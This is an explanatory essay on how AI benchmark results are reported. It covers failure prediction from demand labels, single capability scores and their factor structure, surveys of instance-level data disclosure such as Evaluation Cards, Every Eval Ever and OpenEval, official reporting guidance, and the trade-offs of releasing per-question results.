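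On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand labels was no better at separating successes from failures than a fine-tuned LLaMA model that used the text. On new benchmarks, it led by about 0.05. Its advantage in calibration was clearer. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.12 for LLaMA. Not counting the labeling itself, training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that the demand labels also predicted better than a classification by subject area, which is closer to the breakdowns benchmarks normally offer.

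Of the models tested, GPT-4o had the most predictable results. It had also labelled the questions, which could explain this, but its results on familiar tasks were also the most predictable with the two text-based predictors, which did not use the labels.

A more serious limitation is that predictions on new benchmarks weakened more for o1 than for GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The team attributes the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of extremely hard questions, which leaves few failures to learn from. That shortage is likely to get worse as models improve, so today's systems may be harder to predict with these scales until someone extends them.

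### What a single score captures

Averages are still useful. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Burden, who co-wrote the *Science* article, accepts that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, although the scores don't show how capable either is. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as inherently built to compare systems. For that purpose, a single number loses little information if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

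To a large extent, they do. Two months after the *Science* article, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. From this it follows that one weighted sum of the scores can account for at least

(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 ≈ 58%

of the variation between models, once every task is put on the same scale. Three factors, which the team interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82%.

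Burnell, Hao and colleagues concluded that the models have more than one underlying ability, but their evidence for exactly three factors is weak. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the three-factor model scored 0.70 on one measure of fit, when social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had only 29 models. The 2026 paper also describes a later analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who obtained an acceptable fit with two factors. One of those factors contributed heavily to every benchmark, which better supports a general score.

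A general score can hide a trade-off. In the 2023 data, models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Averaging the two scores would partly cancel these effects.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, is a more careful single score than a plain average. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time, using a formula of this kind:

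expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply a benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, the index can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

The same formula explains how scores can rank models well but predict a particular failure poorly. Suppose that α is 1, two models have capabilities of 2 and 1, and an easy and a hard benchmark have difficulties of 0 and 3. The stronger model should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, and the weaker model 73% and 12%. The ranking is right on both benchmarks, but the stronger model's average of 57.5% is about 30 points off its score on each. Even if a single number described a model's ability perfectly, predicting a failure would also require knowing how hard the task is.

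Real questions fit the formula less neatly, because different questions are hard for different models. In Jiang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro data, the average discrimination works out to about 0.46. For a question with that value, performance on the rest of the exam accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Over 1,000 questions, most of the remaining variation cancels out, so the ranking is stable, but someone who relies on a model for one narrow kind of question doesn't benefit from this.

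## How much evaluators now publish

This analysis requires evaluators to release their instance-level results, which they rarely do. Burnell and colleagues cited a finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report their results.

### Where the 4% came from

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed how well AI researchers document their experiments. They examined 400 papers, 100 from each of four meetings of two general AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, between 2013 and 2016. For each of the 325 empirical papers, they recorded whether the authors had shared their data, code and results. Results were the actual output of the experiment, such as the classes a program assigned or the decisions it made. Twelve of these papers, or 3.7%, shared their results.

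The survey measured something close to what the *Science* article means by instance-level results. But the papers it covered were about seven to ten years old by April 2023, even though the article calls the analysis "recent". Given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. Eight of the twelve papers came from IJCAI 2016, but only two came from AAAI that year, so the sample doesn't show whether sharing was becoming more common.

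Researchers had certainly begun to share code more often. In the survey, 8% of papers shared the code for their method. Gundersen reported in a later magazine column that about 75% of submissions came with code after two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, introduced a voluntary reproducibility checklist. The two percentages come from different conferences, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a conference can change what researchers share within a few years. Code only partly substitutes for results, because anyone who has it must still pay to run the evaluation again. Since sharing habits can change this quickly, the 4% figure was weak evidence about practice in 2023, though the article may still have been right that released results were rare.

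### What the 2026 surveys counted

Two more recent surveys cover far more results, but they measure something else. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, they also include the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

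Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum length from 95.6%. Every result for agents lacked the plan and the limits. Reuel and colleagues also found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported 0.0%.

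The team gathered the records behind these percentages mostly automatically, so a temperature mentioned only in a paper's appendix might count as missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or three of the 28 fields in the team's scheme. This low median partly reflects gaps in the team's sources, because the team had matching descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks and at least one of the 28 fields exists only in *Evaluation Cards*.

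*Evaluation Cards* also shows that people seldom check published scores. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Batzner and colleagues conducted the other survey, using the *Every Eval Ever* database. By May 2026 the database held results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The two surveys are not independent, because *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from this database.

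The share of records that name the platform that ran the model depends heavily on how one averages. It is 27% if each of the 31 formats counts equally, but only about 2% if each record does. When formats count equally, evaluators disclose the temperature slightly less often than the platform, at 23% compared with 27%. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an introduction to the project, makes temperature disclosure look about ten times as common as platform disclosure, because it puts the 2% for platforms next to a figure of "less than 25%" for temperature that gives equal weight to each format.

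Neither survey repeats the 4% measurement. Both count the settings that evaluators disclose, and an evaluator could disclose every setting while publishing only an average. Batzner and colleagues describe data on single examples as rare in current reporting but give no percentage. Their own format has an optional file for instance-level results. The surveys therefore support the complaint that evaluators document scores badly, but they can't show whether the share of evaluators who release full results has risen since 2016.

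### What evaluators release

When evaluators release their results, they often include a lot of detail. HELM's files for each run contain the prompts, the reference answers, the model's outputs and the statistics for each question. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log that also includes software versions, token counts and error messages. For agents, *Every Eval Ever* can store the whole sequence of messages, including every tool call. Burnell and colleagues wanted researchers to release this kind of trace, which evaluation software now records automatically.

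The largest collection described in these projects is OpenEval, the archive behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, or about 67 per question. Each entry records the original question separately from the exact input the model received, which may include added instructions or worked examples. If another model graded the answer, the entry can name that model and include its grading checklist, as a sample record on the OpenEval website shows. Without these details, a reader could not tell whether a low score was due to the answer or the grader.

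The archive covers between 11 and 252 models per dataset. With 11 models, a question's discrimination must be above about 0.6 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% threshold. So the archive can't reliably identify bad questions in the datasets with the fewest models.

OpenEval also has no dedicated field for the features of a single question, though contributors can attach tags to a whole benchmark. Someone who wants to know whether models fail on questions with negations, for example, would have to label the questions first. The archive still meets much of the article's guidance on releasing results.

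Developers contribute very little to these collections. Batzner and colleagues list Google DeepMind as the source of 108 of about 230,000 results. OpenAI is not on the list, although its GPT-4o is the most frequently evaluated model in the database. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, so most public results of this kind for these systems come from tests run by others.

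Even the averages that developers publish elsewhere can be hard to interpret. In *EvalCards*, a separate project from *Evaluation Cards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to summarise the published evaluations of several models on a standard form. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they listed scores on 11 benchmarks but could state the metric for only five, so a user who wanted to know where the model fails would first have to find out what some of its scores measure. They listed no safety evaluation and no risk assessment by an outsider for the model. For OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, they could state the metric for all nine capability benchmarks.

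### What official guidance recommends

Governments have begun to publish advice on reporting, but it mostly concerns the context of a score. One example is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which appears on a Canadian government website and comes from the AAIMES Network, an international group of public bodies that test advanced AI. The network recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, at a minimum, state the evaluation's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It does not ask them to break down scores by feature or release results for each instance.

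The network does ask for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and the network warns that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

Instance-level results would allow a more precise comparison. Suppose two models score 83% and 87% on the same 500 questions. Their intervals, about 80–86% and 84–90%, overlap. But suppose the results for each question show that only the second model is right on 40 questions and only the first is right on 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Readers can't learn this from the averages and intervals, which don't show how often the models fail on the same questions. Releasing the results for each question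 would therefore serve the network's own aim of helping readers interpret differences between scores.

Dhar and colleagues point out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test general-purpose models with systemic risk. But developers can do this without publishing the result for each question.

### Objections to releasing results

The AAIMES Network also lists material that evaluators should withhold, including test sets that could end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues argue that secrecy makes such contamination harder to prevent as well as to detect, because developers can't filter test questions out of their training data if they don't know the questions. They suggest three safeguards: holding back part of each benchmark, giving access only to researchers who register and accept conditions, and releasing questions after a delay. They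 acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice.

The network is more pessimistic. It thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. A filter that looks for the original questions could easily miss the new ones.

A small held-back portion is also unreliable for detecting contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its makers withhold 200. If a model scores around 80%, its public and hidden scores would have to differ by more than about six percentage points to distinguish the gap from sampling error. Contamination that added three or four points to the public score would usually go unnoticed.

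Evaluators can provide much of the value of instance-level results without publishing the questions. Anyone can calculate each question's difficulty and discrimination from a table of scores alone, and breaking results down by feature requires only the scores and the feature labels. An evaluator could release these and keep the questions, answers and model outputs private. Outsiders could not check the labels or read a suspicious question, so someone independent would still need full access. Releasing only scores and labels would fall short of the article's guidelines, but it would reveal far more than an average and give developers little to train on.

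Effort is a weaker reason not to release results. As Jiang and colleagues point out, models have already produced their responses by the time an evaluator calculates an average, so releasing them requires no new test runs. The evaluator still has to convert, check and upload the files, but OpenEval and *Every Eval Ever* both provide software that helps with this. By contrast, IBM Research reports that reproducing the aggregate results in *Every Eval Ever* could cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. However, the benefit of release goes mainly to other people, and an evaluator who gains nothing from it won't do it just because it takes little work. A shared archive also needs continuing money and staff.

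Privacy is a harder problem for tests that use personal data, such as medical images. Restricting access can help, but Jiang and colleagues concede that registering researchers does not remove legal limits on sharing. Delaying publication doesn't help, because a patient's record remains private after the embargo ends.

The instance-level results of some safety tests are themselves dangerous. A log of successful attempts to make a model explain how to build a weapon would contain both the method of attack and the explanation. The *Science* article does not mention this danger. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators publicly describe how they built and validated such a test, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples, but share the sensitive details only with developers, governments and other vetted bodies. This exception to full release is convincing, but it covers only hazardous material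 and would not justify withholding a model's answers to school mathematics problems.

Commercial secrecy has no comparable technical solution, because companies may not want others to examine their results. *Every Eval Ever* can mark a setting as missing, and *Evaluation Cards* displays such gaps, but neither project can make a company fill them. Reuel and colleagues deliberately avoid grades and pass marks because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard. This may put some pressure on developers, although a developer has little reason to be embarrassed by a gap that almost all of them share.

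### How much the article changed

The clearest sign of the article's influence is in *Every Eval Ever*, where Batzner and colleagues cite it when they explain why their format includes a file for instance-level results. The article seems to have supplied an argument for that part of the design, but the project had other origins. According to IBM Research, it began with a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and its organisers modelled the design process on Croissant, a standard for documenting datasets.

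Dhar and colleagues used the article as one of seven starting points for a literature review that grew to 68 papers, and they cite it on the limited availability of results. Yet their form has one row for each benchmark, usually with a single score. It has no column for a breakdown of that score and no field for instance-level results, though developers can add links in a footnote. The form is a short summary and has to omit some details, but it omits most of what Burnell and colleagues wanted evaluators to report.

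*Evaluation Cards* comes closer to the article's first guideline. It records scores for parts of a benchmark, such as the algebra problems within a mathematics test, so readers can trace an overall score back to its components. Ten of the twelve people Reuel and colleagues interviewed had mentioned that this kind of detail gets lost. The paper does not cite the *Science* article, but Reuel had worked with four of the article's authors on PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, and could have picked up ideas from them.

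Jiang and colleagues make almost the same demand as the article, that evaluators release instance-level results alongside aggregate scores, but they don't cite the article either. They argue mainly from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have long analysed answers to individual questions. They may well have reached their conclusion independently.

HELM's release of results predates the article, so it isn't evidence of the article's influence. People who wanted more detailed reporting gained a prominent source to cite, but there is little sign that the article persuaded evaluators who had published only averages to release more.
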